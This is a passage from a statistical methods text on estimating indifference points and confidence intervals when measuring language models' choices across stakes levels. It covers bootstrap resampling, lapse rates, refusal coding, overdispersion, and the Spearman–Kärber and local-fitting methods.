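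Wichmann and Hill simulated detection experiments with seven different placements of six stimulus levels. Two of the placements needed nearly 960 trials to give a 68% interval for the slope as narrow as three others gave with about 200. The better placements included levels where subjects were right more than 90% of the time. In one comparison with 120 trials, moving a single level from about 75% to above 95% correct made the interval for the threshold less than a third as wide, after allowing for error in the fitted curve.

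The same reason applies to dilemmas. Answers at a nearly unanimous level vary little, so they constrain the curve tightly, and Wichmann and Hill note that in yes-or-no tasks this also holds near zero. But the effect is smaller, because a dilemma curve has two informative ends and missing one matters less. On 0-to-100% curves, doubling the spacing of the levels changed Foster and Bischof's errors by less than a fifth.

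Wichmann and Hill also fitted four similar S-shaped curves to the same simulated data. The choice of curve explained only 0.13% of the variation in interval width at the curve's midpoint, but 11% at the point one-fifth of the way up. An indifference point is a midpoint, so the width of its interval probably depends little on choosing a logistic curve over a similar one. The choice would probably matter more for an interval around the stakes at which the model breaks its promise 20% of the time.

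Their rejection of large-sample formulas for most realistic experiments is the finding that applies least to indifference points. In a thesis from the same year, Hill confirmed that the formulas give unbalanced 95.4% intervals in detection tasks even without stray answers, but found no such problem on 0-to-100% curves with 120 or more trials. With 100 answers and a well-fitting curve, the researcher in the promise example gains little from a bootstrap except a check on the formulas.

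One of Hill's warnings applies to both kinds of task. Researchers often look at the first answers and then add levels near the apparent switch, but an ordinary bootstrap treats the final levels as fixed in advance. When Hill simulated experiments with levels added this way, coverage for the midpoint fell, and it fell further with few trials. He recommends simulating the choice of levels as well, which is possible only if the researcher followed an explicit rule.

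### Resamples with no finite slope

With few answers per level, some resamples have no best-fitting slope. Suppose that all the simulated answers at $1 and $10 keep the promise and all those at $1,000 and $10,000 break it. Whatever happens at $100, a steeper curve always fits better, and the fitting software either fails or stops at some arbitrarily large number. Statisticians call such data separated. The chance of separation in a parametric resample from the promise curve depends strongly on the number of answers:

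| Answers per level | Resamples with no finite slope |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.01% |

A researcher with only 25 answers would not know this curve. She might have counts of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, which give an indifference point of $79 and a slope of 1.8. Since this slope is steeper than 1.59, separation is more common, occurring in about 17% of resamples.

If she discards the separated resamples, she removes the steepest slopes. The 97.5th percentile of the remaining slopes is about the 81st percentile of the full set, so a slope interval labelled 95% contains about 79% of the resampled slopes. If she caps the slope at 20 instead, the upper limit is just the cap she chose. The interval for the indifference point is affected less, because about 85% of the separated resamples put that point at exactly $100, well inside the interval.

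Some software hides the problem by penalizing large slopes, so that the fitted slope is always finite. *ExpSeek* uses the default settings of the scikit-learn library, which apply such a penalty. The same penalty would lower the slope in the promise example from 1.59 to 1.47, or to 1.25 if there were a quarter as many answers in the same proportions. A bootstrap of penalized fits measures the variation of these reduced slopes.

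Percentiles need only an ordering, so the researcher can keep the separated resamples and rank their slopes as infinite, which makes the upper limit infinite too. This is more honest than capping the slopes, but too pessimistic, because a vertical step could not have produced one broken promise out of five at $10 and one kept promise out of five at $1,000. The profile likelihood method, which uses only the observed answers, gives an upper limit of about 3.5. The BCa correction could make the bootstrap limit finite only by moving it from the 97.5th percentile to below the 83rd. The profile interval is therefore the better choice for slopes from very small samples.

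In their comparison, Foster and Bischof computed the "true" spread after excluding data sets that had no usable fit or whose estimates exceeded 20 times the range of the levels. In one case with five trials at each of five levels, which they had enumerated exhaustively in earlier work, this rule excluded 4.2% of the distinct pairs of estimates. Their results therefore describe the bootstrap's accuracy in studies where the fit succeeded.

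Flat curves cause the opposite failure. For the model that broke its promise 8, 8, 10, 12 and 12 times, about 5% of resamples give a curve that falls as the stakes rise, and many others give one that is nearly level. Under a normal approximation, the percentile interval for this model's indifference point runs from less than a cent to a few million dollars. This is much wider than the delta interval, but both are finite and so exclude amounts that are consistent with the model's answers.

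### What to resample

The bootstrap interval accounts only for the variation that the resampling reproduces. The algorithm above resamples single answers, so it gives a same-prompt interval.

*ExpSeek* pools all its observations before resampling. This suits data whose levels were not set in advance. In the promise example, however, the researcher fixed the number of answers at each level, and pooling would make that number vary between resamples, typically from 16 to 24. Pooling also treats every step as independent, but steps a program takes within one task probably resemble each other.

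Resampling whole stakes levels simulates repeating the study with newly chosen amounts. It can reveal a dependence on particular amounts, such as a model's odd reaction to round numbers, but it needs many levels. With five levels, only 4% of resamples contain all of them, and about 10% contain only two distinct levels, in which case the curve passes exactly through both observed proportions. Resampling would also treat the five powers of ten as a random sample of possible amounts, although the researcher chose them.

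Answers often come in groups, and it is then usually right to resample whole groups. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resamples entire simulated participants, each a separate run of one model with its own selection and order of stimuli. This preserves the similarity among answers within a run. The resulting intervals cover variation in stimuli, order and random draws for that model and its settings. The paper states that they do not describe a population of people, models or model versions. Some of its intervals also hold an earlier fitted stage fixed, so they omit the uncertainty from that stage. An interval for an exchange rate computed from two fitted curves would likewise omit uncertainty if the researcher refitted only one curve in each resample.

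When two conditions share the same items, the bootstrap should resample items and keep each item's answers from both conditions together. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping every model's answers to each one with and without a misleading cue. A question that is hard in both conditions then largely cancels out of the difference between them. The resampling reuses the recorded answers, however, and the paper notes that its intervals leave out variation between runs.

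The number of groups limits the precision, even when each group contains many answers. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, has 800 responses in each main condition, but they come from only 40 scenarios in 19 families. The study resamples the families 10,000 times and notes that more repetitions make the calculation smoother but don't add scenarios.

For a claim about how much a model values a promise, the group to resample is the prompt wording, along with its answers at every stakes level. The researcher in the promise example has only one wording, so every resample would be identical and the interval would have zero width. With three wordings, there are only 10 different resamples. Even with five, the bootstrap standard error of an average over wordings is about 11% too small, because the spread within a small sample understates the spread in the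 population.

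## Answers the curve does not describe: lapses, refusals and reversals

Every interval so far depends on the logistic curve describing the answers correctly. If a language model's answers follow another pattern, collecting more of them only narrows the interval around the wrong amount.

### Lapses

The logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so it implies that a model almost always chooses the same way at extreme stakes. Real choosers are less reliable. A person in a detection experiment may blink and miss an obvious flash, and a language model may misread the prompt and keep the promise with $10,000 at stake. Psychophysicists call such answers lapses. The lapse rate is the share of answers that go the unexpected way however extreme the stakes are, and a curve can have one at each end:

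p = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here F is the logistic curve, γ is the lapse rate at low stakes and λ is the lapse rate at high stakes. If both are 0.05, the probability of breaking the promise rises from 5% and levels off at 95%.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, build lapses into a model of how language models play economic games. The player picks an option at random with probability ε, so with two options γ and λ are both ε/2. They ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times, partly to help estimate this rate. But many analysts set the lapse rate to zero or a small constant, and Treutwein and Strasburger note that these analysts often don't check whether the value is right.

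In the companion to their bootstrap paper, Wichmann and Hill (2001) show how much a single lapse can change a fitted slope. Their hypothetical observer has completed 299 trials of a detection task at six intensities, with no errors at the highest. On the last trial, at the highest intensity, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, and the fitted slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve put the chance of an error at that intensity close to zero, so the whole curve has to flatten to fit the error. If the lapse rate λ is free to vary, its estimate is 1.4% and the slope is 1.062.

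They then simulated 672,000 experiments with true lapse rates from 0 to 5%, and fixed λ at zero when fitting half of them. In those fits, slope estimates were up to 30% too low, and threshold estimates were off by up to 8% of the range of intensities. These errors were about as large with 960 trials as with 120. Since confidence intervals shrink with more trials, the larger experiments were more misleading, and the true value was frequently outside the 95% interval.

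Wichmann and Hill reported that letting λ vary between 0 and 6% made the estimates essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. Prins tried to replicate this in 2012 and still found systematic biases in thresholds and slopes, especially when an adaptive procedure had chosen the stimulus levels. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, fitting software that Prins co-wrote, a free lapse rate causes trouble when few or no trials fall where the curve has almost levelled off, because the data then contain almost no information about lapses. A researcher who wants to estimate lapse rates therefore needs to include stakes well above and well below the indifference point.

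The promise example has too few such answers. The slope is 1.59 with no lapses and 2.16 with both lapse rates fixed at 5%, and the log-likelihood is −38.8 in both fits. The indifference point is also $100 in both because the counts are symmetric, but an interval for the slope that allowed for lapses would have a higher upper limit than the one computed earlier.

Lapses at one end only are worse, because the stakes at which F crosses one half are then no longer the stakes at which the model breaks its promise half the time. Suppose F crosses one half at $100 with a slope of 1.59, but the model keeps its promise in 20% of answers whatever the stakes, so that λ = 0.2 and γ = 0. The model then breaks the promise half the time where F is 0.625, at about $210. Psychophysicists usually report the $100, because they regard lapses as a nuisance that hides the underlying threshold. Lapses are less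 obviously a nuisance in a language model, and by definition the indifference point is the $210. A paper that fits lapse rates should state which of the two it reports.

### Refusals

Language models also decline to choose. Suppose a second model does so more often as the stakes rise:

| Stakes | Breaks the promise | Keeps it | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| $10 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| $100 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
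| $1,000 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| $10,000 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If the researcher leaves the refusals out, the indifference point is about $120. If she counts them as breaking the promise, it is about $70. If she counts them as keeping it, because a model that does nothing has not broken a promise, it is about $3,700. The choice of coding rule changes the result by a factor of about 50, a much wider range than the sampling intervals computed for the original example.

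Published studies handle refusals differently. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) pressed models that avoided a clear choice and recorded a refusal only if they persisted. This yields more usable answers, but the extra answers are responses to a different prompt. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave a LLaMA model a personality questionnaire and treated refusals as missing. Only 37 of 1,500 answers were refusals, but the study's rule for incomplete questionnaires excluded 5 of 15 profiles.

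If a model is not allowed to refuse, a 50% choice rate could come from a balanced trade-off or from the model having no view and picking an option arbitrarily. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the additional options "Equal Preference" and "Depends" when asking them to state their preferences, and the models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases. The study excluded these answers because it needed strict rankings. A forced choice would have turned them into apparent preferences.

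Leaving refusals out is defensible if the paper states that its claim covers only the answers in which the model chose, 78 of 100 in the example. Either way, the counts at each level belong in the paper so that readers can apply a different rule.

### When no level reaches 50%

Suppose a third model breaks its promise 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 times out of 20. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about $79,000, eight times the highest amount tested. A curve that levels off at 40% fits slightly better and never reaches 50%. The answers are consistent with either a high indifference point or none, so the researcher should report "not reached by $10,000".

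Cedro and colleagues report such cases as limits. Mixtral, an older open-weight model, rejected every reward for accepting pain, so its price appears as more than €1,000. It accepted every reward for waiting an hour for food, so that price appears as less than €0.10. But the paper also gives Mixtral an average price of €252.72 across four scenarios, which results only if the two limits are averaged as though they were measurements. If the rewards had gone up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused, the same calculation would give about €2,500. Mixtral's median price is about €5.40 in both cases, because the extreme values affect the median only through their order.

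### Quirks of single amounts

It is reasonable to treat 20 answers to one prompt in fresh conversations as coin tosses. But the results at the five levels may scatter around the curve more than independent coin tosses would, which is called overdispersion. Each amount changes the text of the prompt slightly, and the model may react to "$1,000" for reasons unrelated to its size, as with the round-number rewards that some models rejected in *Cash or Comfort?*. In people, overdispersion comes mostly from drifting attention. A language model doesn't tire in a fresh conversation, but its reaction to a particular wording recurs every time the researcher sends that prompt.

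The beta-binomial model describes this scatter with one extra number, η, between 0 and 1. Each level has its own probability of breaking the promise, drawn at random around the curve's value *p* with variance η²p(1 − p). Kish's design effect for *n* answers at one level is then 1 + (n − 1)η². If η is 0.2, 20 answers at one level give about as much information as 11 independent ones, and 200 give about as much as 22. No number of answers at one level can give more information than 25 independent ones.

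For the promise curve, this gives approximately:

| Design | Interval ignoring quirks | Interval with η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 levels, 20 answers each | $44–$226 | $34–$295 |
| 5 levels, 200 answers each | $77–$129 | $46–$216 |
| 50 levels from $1 to $10,000, 20 answers each | $79–$127 | $73–$137 |

The last two designs use the same number of answers, but only the one with more levels averages out the quirks. Even unlimited answers at five levels would leave an interval of about $48 to $207. The extra levels should include amounts such as $370, so that they don't all share a round-number quirk.

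A similar problem arises when language models judge the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared a statistical model that treats repeated judgments as independent with a beta-binomial model, using judgments that also had human labels. On one benchmark, the intervals that assumed independence were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial intervals and contained the true rate of false acceptances in none of 21 settings, compared with 90% for the beta-binomial intervals.

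### Checking the fit

The usual measure of how far the answers lie from the curve is the deviance:

D = 2 Σ n[y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p))]

At each level, *y* is the observed proportion and *p* the fitted one, and a term counts as zero when its *y* or 1 − *y* is zero. The textbook test compares D with a chi-squared distribution, but Wichmann and Hill found this unreliable with fewer than 20 answers per level and occasionally with 50. They instead compute the deviance of each of 10,000 parametric bootstrap resamples and judge the fit poor if the observed deviance exceeds 97.5% of the simulated ones. Refitting the curve to every resample makes the test stricter.

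For the promise example, D is 0.2, whereas chance alone would give an average of about 3 after refitting. The example's data are invented, so they can fit the curve this closely. Wichmann and Hill regard a fit that is too good in real data as a warning that someone may have removed outliers.

In a small study, a normal deviance is only weak evidence that the curve fits. Counting the second model's refusals as kept promises gives a D of only 3.8, although the curve keeps rising at the top and the observed rate does not. Patterns in the errors can reveal a poor fit that their total misses. In one of Wichmann and Hill's experiments, the deviance was normal, but the errors correlated at −0.61 with the fitted values, which was enough to reject the curve's shape.

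They also test for outliers by dropping each level in turn and refitting. If the deviance falls by more than 6.63, the level is probably an outlier, and they advise collecting more data at that level. With a language model, more answers to the same prompt would mostly repeat the odd result. Trying $900 and $1,100 would show whether the problem is confined to $1,000 or the curve itself bends.

### Intervals that allow for extra scatter

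Rejecting a curve leaves the researcher without an interval. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) therefore fits the beta-binomial model and lets η widen the interval until the data are consistent with the curve. This Bayesian method combines the answers with prior assumptions about the threshold, width, lapse rates and η to produce credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

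They tested it on simulated observers with 50 to 800 trials each, using 1,000 data sets per condition. With η at 0.2, the 95% intervals for threshold and width covered the true values 92% to 97% of the time. With η at 0.5, coverage fell to around 80% for the threshold and 85% for the width when the trials were grouped into five or ten levels, because the default prior treats that much scatter as unlikely. Among 489 real data sets from visual experiments, few had an η near 0.2 and none exceeded 0.35. The 0.2 used above is only an illustration, because no comparable survey of language models supports it.

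Schütt and colleagues say that estimating η takes about ten levels or more. The promise example has only five, so the prior would largely determine the estimate. They also recommend adding trials per level rather than adding levels, because small groups of trials provide little information about overdispersion. That advice suits human observers, whose lapses of attention come and go. If a model instead responds oddly to particular amounts, a researcher needs enough answers per level to detect this, and should use any remaining trials to test new amounts.

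### Curves that turn back

Higher stakes do not always push a model in one direction. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) rescaled the payoffs in cooperation games and found that five models moved in different and often opposite directions. In Keeling and colleagues' game, which traded points against pain, a model returned to seeking points when the pain was "excruciating". Cedro and colleagues found a reversal at the other extreme, where some models turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, even though a shorter wait should make a reward easier to accept. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. Asking them to reason first reduced or removed this effect.

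Suppose a fourth model breaks its promise 1, 8, 17, 12 and 3 times out of 20. Its rate of promise-breaking crosses 50% twice, at roughly $15 on the way up and $1,500 on the way down, so it has no single indifference point. A logistic curve cannot both rise and fall. The fitted curve rises very slightly and crosses 50% at about $16,000, where the model in fact nearly always keeps its promise. The deviance is 38, so the check easily detects the poor fit.

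Lapse rates can't fix the fit, because they flatten a curve's ends but don't make it reverse direction. The beta-binomial model would treat the reversal as random scatter and return a very wide interval, which wrongly suggests that the model has no clear preference at any amount. For the rare data that no S-shaped curve describes, Schütt and colleagues point to locally fitted curves, which assume no overall shape. The researcher can then test more amounts around both crossings and report each with its own interval. She should also test amounts above $10,000 before calling any model's switch final, because the original promise data would look the same if the curve turned back at $100,000.

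## The Spearman–Kärber method and other estimates without a fitted curve

A researcher who doubts that a model's answers follow a logistic curve can estimate the indifference point without fitting one. The best-known method is Spearman–Kärber, which needs only arithmetic. The psychologist Charles Spearman published it in 1908, and Kärber described it again in 1931 for drug tests.

### An average of switching amounts

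The model in the promise example broke its promise in 15% of answers at $10 and in 50% at $100. The Spearman–Kärber method treats this rise as if 35% of the answers switched midway between the two amounts on the log scale, at about $32. Toxicologists can take this switching fairly literally, because each animal has some dose that is just enough to kill it, but for a language model it only summarizes the frequencies.

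The estimate is the average of the midpoints, weighted by the rises:

x̄ = Σ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)/2

The rises have to add up to 1, so the frequencies must start at 0 and end at 1, but the promise data run only from 5% to 95%. Hoekstra (1988), in *Estimators for the LC50*, describes the conventional remedy of adding an untested level at each end and assuming frequencies of 0 and 1 there. In this example, the added levels are $0.10 and $100,000.

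| Gap | Rise in frequency | Midpoint (log10) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (assumed) to $1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.025 |
| $1 to $10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| $10 to $100 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.525 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.350 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 (assumed) | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.225 |

The products add up to 2, or $100.

The variance follows from rearranging the sum. Each observed frequency appears twice, with a plus sign in the gap below it and a minus sign in the gap above. Collecting the two terms gives

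x̄ = (xₖ + xₖ₊₁)/2 − Σ pᵢ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)/2

where xₖ is the highest tested level and xₖ₊₁ the assumed one above it. The first part is a constant. The rest is a weighted sum of independent frequencies, each with variance p(1 − p)/n, so

Var(x̄) = Σ [(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)/2]² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

In the promise example every weight is 1. The values of p(1 − p) add up to 0.60, and dividing by 20 gives a variance of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.17. The 95% interval runs from about $46 to $219, compared with $44 to $226 from the delta method. Some analysts divide by n − 1 instead of n, which gives $45 to $223.

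The rearranged formula also shows that, when the levels are equally spaced and have equal numbers of answers, the estimate depends only on the total number of broken promises. Here the estimate is 4.5 − 50/20, and one more broken promise at any level lowers it by 0.05, or about 11%.

The agreement with the logistic fit is expected. According to Hoekstra, David Finney showed in 1953 that the two estimates are equivalent when the true curve is logistic and equally spaced levels cover all of it. The Spearman–Kärber interval is slightly narrower here because it treats the two assumed frequencies as certain. This assumption introduces little error, since the fitted curve gives a chance near 1% of a broken promise at $0.10.

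Hoekstra compared the intervals on 1,000 simulated data sets for each of four logistic curves, with 10 observations at each of 10 levels. The true midpoint fell at random between the two middle levels. The logistic fit needs at least two levels with mixed answers, so its figures describe only the data sets that had them:

| Slope per level | Spearman–Kärber coverage | Delta coverage | Fieller coverage | Data sets without two mixed levels |
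|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 91.5% | 98.2% | 100% | 89.0% |

The promise example has a slope of 1.59 per level, which puts it between the first two rows, where the choice hardly matters. With steep curves, the Spearman–Kärber interval becomes somewhat too narrow.

A steep curve also biases the Spearman–Kärber estimate, and collecting more answers does not remove the bias. Suppose a model has a slope of 6 and a true indifference point of $178, and the researcher tests powers of ten. The estimate settles near $213 because the levels are too far apart to locate the switch between them. At a slope of 1.59, the bias is far below 1%.

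### A spread in place of a slope

Without a curve there is no slope to report, but the rises also have a standard deviation, which measures how gradual the switch is. If the switches are spread evenly within each gap, the variance is

s² = Σ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)[(mᵢ − x̄)² + wᵢ²/12]

where mᵢ is the gap's midpoint and wᵢ its width. For the promise example, s² is 1.25 + 0.08 = 1.33, and the spread *s* is 1.15 log10 units. A logistic curve with slope *b* has a standard deviation of 1.81/b, so this spread corresponds to a slope of 1.57. The fitted slope was 1.59.

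The delta method gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the spread and an interval from 0.85 to 1.46, which corresponds to slopes between 2.1 and 1.2. This interval is narrower than the one from the logistic fit, again because of the assumed ends.

The slopes match closely partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancel in this example. Spreading the switches evenly across wide gaps makes the change look more gradual than it is, while cutting off the curve's tails at the assumed ends makes the change look sharper. If the researcher had put the assumed levels at $0.01 and $1,000,000, the spread would be 1.28 and the equivalent slope 1.42. The indifference point would stay at $100 because the two levels move symmetrically, but its interval would widen to $43–$235.

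### Frequencies that stop short of 0 or 1

The assumed levels matter more when the tested range is off-centre. For the model that broke its promise 0, 1, 3, 10 and 17 times, the logistic fit gave $975. The researcher needs no extra level at the bottom, but she has to assume a level at the top where the frequency reaches 1. The Spearman–Kärber estimate is $891 if she assumes $100,000 and $1,059 if she assumes $1,000,000.

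The result can be badly misleading for the model that broke its promise 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 times and so never reached 50%. The Spearman–Kärber formula gives an indifference point of about $7,100, with an interval from $3,450 to $14,500. Most of this estimate comes from the assumption that the frequency jumps from 30% to 100% between $10,000 and $100,000. The estimate is also below $10,000, an amount at which the model kept its promise in 14 of 20 answers.

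Hoekstra therefore recommends fitting a curve when the frequency is above 10% at the lowest level or below 90% at the highest, provided that at least three levels have mixed answers. The promise data meet this criterion.

Trimming removes the need for assumed levels. To trim 10% from each end, the researcher joins the observed frequencies with straight lines and finds where the lines cross 10% and 90%. In the promise example, they cross at about $3 and $3,200. She discards everything outside these points, rescales the remaining 80% to run from 0 to 1, and takes the average as before. The estimate is still $100, with an interval of about $43 to $232.

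For the model with 17 broken promises at the top level, trimming 15% gives an estimate of $1,000 and an interval from about $450 to $2,240. This is close to the profile likelihood interval of $440 to $2,400, and it involves no invented observation. For the model that stopped at 30%, the trimmed method correctly gives no estimate, however much is trimmed, because the observed frequency never reaches 50%.

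Trimming also limits the effect of lapses. If the lapse rate at high stakes is 5%, each additional tenfold level at the top adds 0.05 to the untrimmed estimate on the log10 scale, so extending the range from $10,000 to $10 billion would double the estimate in dollars. Once the trimming exceeds 5%, the added levels have almost no effect.

How much to trim is less clear. Martin Hamilton, who introduced the method with two colleagues in 1977, later recommended 10% or 20% on the basis of simulations. James and colleagues (1984) found that 5% worked well and that heavier trimming was never more efficient than none. Hoekstra traced the disagreement to the placement of the levels. Hamilton had always put the true midpoint halfway between two levels, where a steep curve produces nearly the same data every time. When Hoekstra placed the midpoint at random between those levels, the mean squared error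 of the most heavily trimmed estimate rose from 0.0035 to 0.0251. Researchers don't know the midpoint in advance, so Hamilton underestimated the error, and light trimming is the better default.

With the maximum trimming, 50%, the estimate is simply the point where the line joining the frequencies crosses one half. In the promise example, this estimate depends almost entirely on the 20 answers at $100. Its standard error is 0.32 instead of 0.17, and the interval runs from about $24 to $420.

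### Reversals and pooling

Even when a model's true choice curve rises with the stakes, the observed frequency can drop from one level to the next, especially with few answers per level. Suppose a model breaks its promise 1, 9, 7, 16 and 19 times out of 20 at five increasing stakes. The drop from 9 to 7 would mean that −10% of the answers switched between $10 and $100.

The standard repair is to pool neighbouring levels whose frequencies are out of order. The researcher divides their total broken promises by their total answers, (9 + 7)/(20 + 20), and assigns the resulting 40% to both levels. If the pooled frequency is lower than the one at the level before, she pools that level too, and continues until no frequency falls. Levels with more answers get more weight. With frequencies of 30%, 28% and 20% from 50, 100 and 40 answers, the pooled value is 51/190, or 27%.

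This procedure is also called monotone regression. Hoekstra notes that the pooled values are the maximum likelihood estimates if one assumes only that the true frequency never falls.

In the example with 9 and 7, pooling leaves the Spearman–Kärber estimate at $79, because the estimate depends only on the total. The spread falls slightly, from 1.42 to 1.39. The point where the line joining the frequencies crosses 50% changes more, from $215 to $178, so pooling matters most when that point is used as the estimate.

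Pooling is appropriate only if the reversal is due to chance. The model that broke its promise 1, 8, 17, 12 and 3 times really does break it less often when the stakes are high. Pooling replaces its last three frequencies with 53%, so the curve appears to level off just above one half. The Spearman–Kärber estimate is $282, although this model usually breaks its promise near that amount. Researchers should therefore look at the unpooled frequencies first.

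### A mean that may not be the 50% point

The Spearman–Kärber estimate is the mean of the switching amounts, while the indifference point is their median. The two are equal if the curve is symmetric about its midpoint, approaching 1 above it in the same way as it approaches 0 below it.

Suppose a model answers 20 times at each of five levels and breaks its promise 0, 12, 16, 18 and 20 times. The frequency rises quickly at first and then slowly. The Spearman–Kärber estimate is $16, but the line joining the frequencies crosses 50% at about $7. A logistic fit has the same problem because its curve is also symmetric, and it gives $15. With only 20 answers per level, the researcher could not be sure that the asymmetry was real. Hoekstra warns that only large data sets with many mixed levels can show asymmetry.

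The choice of scale also affects symmetry. If the researcher applied the same formula to the promise data in plain dollars, with the same assumed ends, the few switches at high stakes would dominate the average and the estimate would be about $3,500.

### Simulations against a fitted curve

The strongest case for the Spearman–Kärber method in psychophysics comes from the psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich (2001). They compared it with probit analysis, which fits a cumulative normal curve by maximum likelihood. They simulated 20 true curves, some symmetric and some heavily skewed, with 5, 11 or 21 equally spaced levels and about 30 to 1,000 trials in total. The levels covered the range over which the true curve rose from 1% to 99%. For each combination, they ran 30,000 simulated experiments.

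These are the standard errors of the location estimates, averaged over the 20 curves and in the curves' own arbitrary units. The last column is the point where the joined-up frequencies cross one half:

| Design | Probit | Spearman–Kärber mean | Interpolated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 levels, 30 trials | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0.289 |
| 5 levels, 100 trials | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| 11 levels, 100 trials | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
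| 11 levels, 1,000 trials | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.081 |

Miller and Ulrich concluded that the Spearman–Kärber mean was the best estimate of location overall. In the design closest to the promise example, with five levels and 100 trials, it was about as precise as probit and had roughly half the bias in estimating the mean. Its 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true mean 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for probit. But with 1,000 trials, probit was slightly more precise at all three numbers of levels.

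The Spearman–Kärber method had a clearer advantage for the spread. With five levels and 100 trials, the standard error of its estimate was 14% of the true value, compared with 17% for probit. Its estimate was less variable even when the true curve was normal, which is surprising because probit then assumes the right shape.

Miller and Ulrich attribute this advantage mainly to the Spearman–Kärber method's assumption that the curve reaches 0 and 1 just outside the tested range. A normal curve has no such limits. The assumption was nearly true in their simulations because they had used the true curve to place the outermost levels. When they used more extreme levels, the advantage shrank or reversed. Part of the advantage therefore came from knowing the range beforehand, and a researcher testing a new dilemma may not know it.

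This objection has limited force for estimates of location. Miller and Ulrich also tried off-centre levels, with one end of the range at the 8% or 92% point of a normal curve, and the mean shifted by no more than 3% of the curve's standard deviation. They still tentatively suggest that the outermost levels should have frequencies of at most 2% and at least 98%. This rule is stricter than Hoekstra's, and the promise data do not meet it.

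The objection matters more for the spread. With five levels and a normal curve, the Spearman–Kärber spread averaged about 10% too high, and more trials did not reduce this bias. Across all 20 curves, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true spread 90.7% of the time with 100 trials but only 63.6% with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around a biased value. The remedy is to use more levels. With 11 levels and 1,000 trials, coverage was 92.6%.

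The simulations favour the Spearman–Kärber *mean*, but they score it against the true mean, and an indifference point is a median. One of the skewed curves had a mean of 4.00 and a median of 3.67. With 11 levels and 300 trials, probit overstated the median by 0.33, and the Spearman–Kärber mean, which was almost unbiased for 4.00, would have overstated it by about as much. Reading off the median directly reduced the bias to 0.02, but it has a larger standard error, shown in the last column of the table. In the five-level design, the increase is equivalent to discarding about half of the trials.

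### Fitting a curve locally

Local linear fitting is a compromise between fitting a single curve and drawing straight lines between points. To estimate the frequency at $100, the researcher fits a straight line in log-odds, as in an ordinary logistic fit, but gives less weight to answers at stakes further from $100. She keeps only the line's value at $100, then repeats the fit at the next amount. These values form a smooth curve that can follow bends in the data.

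The bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall. With bell-shaped weights centered at $100 and a bandwidth of half a log10 unit, the answers at $10 and $1,000 get 14% as much weight as those at $100, and the answers at $1 get almost none. A very large bandwidth reproduces the ordinary logistic fit, while a very small one makes the estimate follow chance variation in the data.

Kamila Żychaluk and David Foster proposed the method for psychophysics in 2009. They choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, which means leaving out some of the data and checking how well the rest predict them. They compared local fits with standard curves, including the normal and the Weibull, on seven data sets from vision and hearing experiments. The local fit was often better and never worse. Seven data sets are too few to show that this always holds, but they were real data, so nobody knew the correct curve.

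One of the example data sets in their software shows why a flexible curve might help. In 104 trials, an observer reported whether flashes of 10 intensities were visible. The detection rate was 0% at the three lowest intensities, stayed between 10% and 20% from 0.4 to 0.7, and then rose from 27% at 0.9 to 80% at 1.1. No logistic curve has such a plateau. A logistic fit puts the 50% point at about 0.95, and the Spearman–Kärber mean, after pooling and with an assumed level at the top, is 0.94. Joining the frequencies with straight lines puts the 50% point at 0.99. The deviance of the logistic fit is about 6, which is unremarkable for 10 levels, so the usual check would not have detected the plateau.

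Local fitting could locate both crossings for the model that returns to its original choice at high stakes, but it needs closely spaced levels. In the promise example, leaving out the answers at $100 would leave a hundredfold gap, and a researcher could learn little from cross-validation about how the curve bends inside it. A researcher who suspects an unusual shape should plan for 10 or more levels. With five levels, she can still compare the Spearman–Kärber and logistic estimates, but their agreement would not rule out an asymmetric curve.

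## Answers that hardly vary

In 2024, Keeling and colleagues tested nine language models, all since superseded, including one whose answers were too consistent for their statistical method. In their game, a model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but they stipulated that picking 3 also caused a moment of pain. They described the pain's intensity either on a numeric scale from 1 to 10 or on a verbal scale from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in eight steps. They ran each version of the game 50 times per model, fitted a logistic curve to the answers, and took −*a*/*b* as the switch point, the same formula as in the promise example.

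On the verbal scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 3 in all 150 answers for the three mildest pains. It avoided the pain in 41 of 50 answers at "moderate" and in every answer from "intense" upwards. Despite this very clear switch, the paper leaves the model out of its plot of fitted curves and gives no slope for it in the results table, citing "perfect separation".

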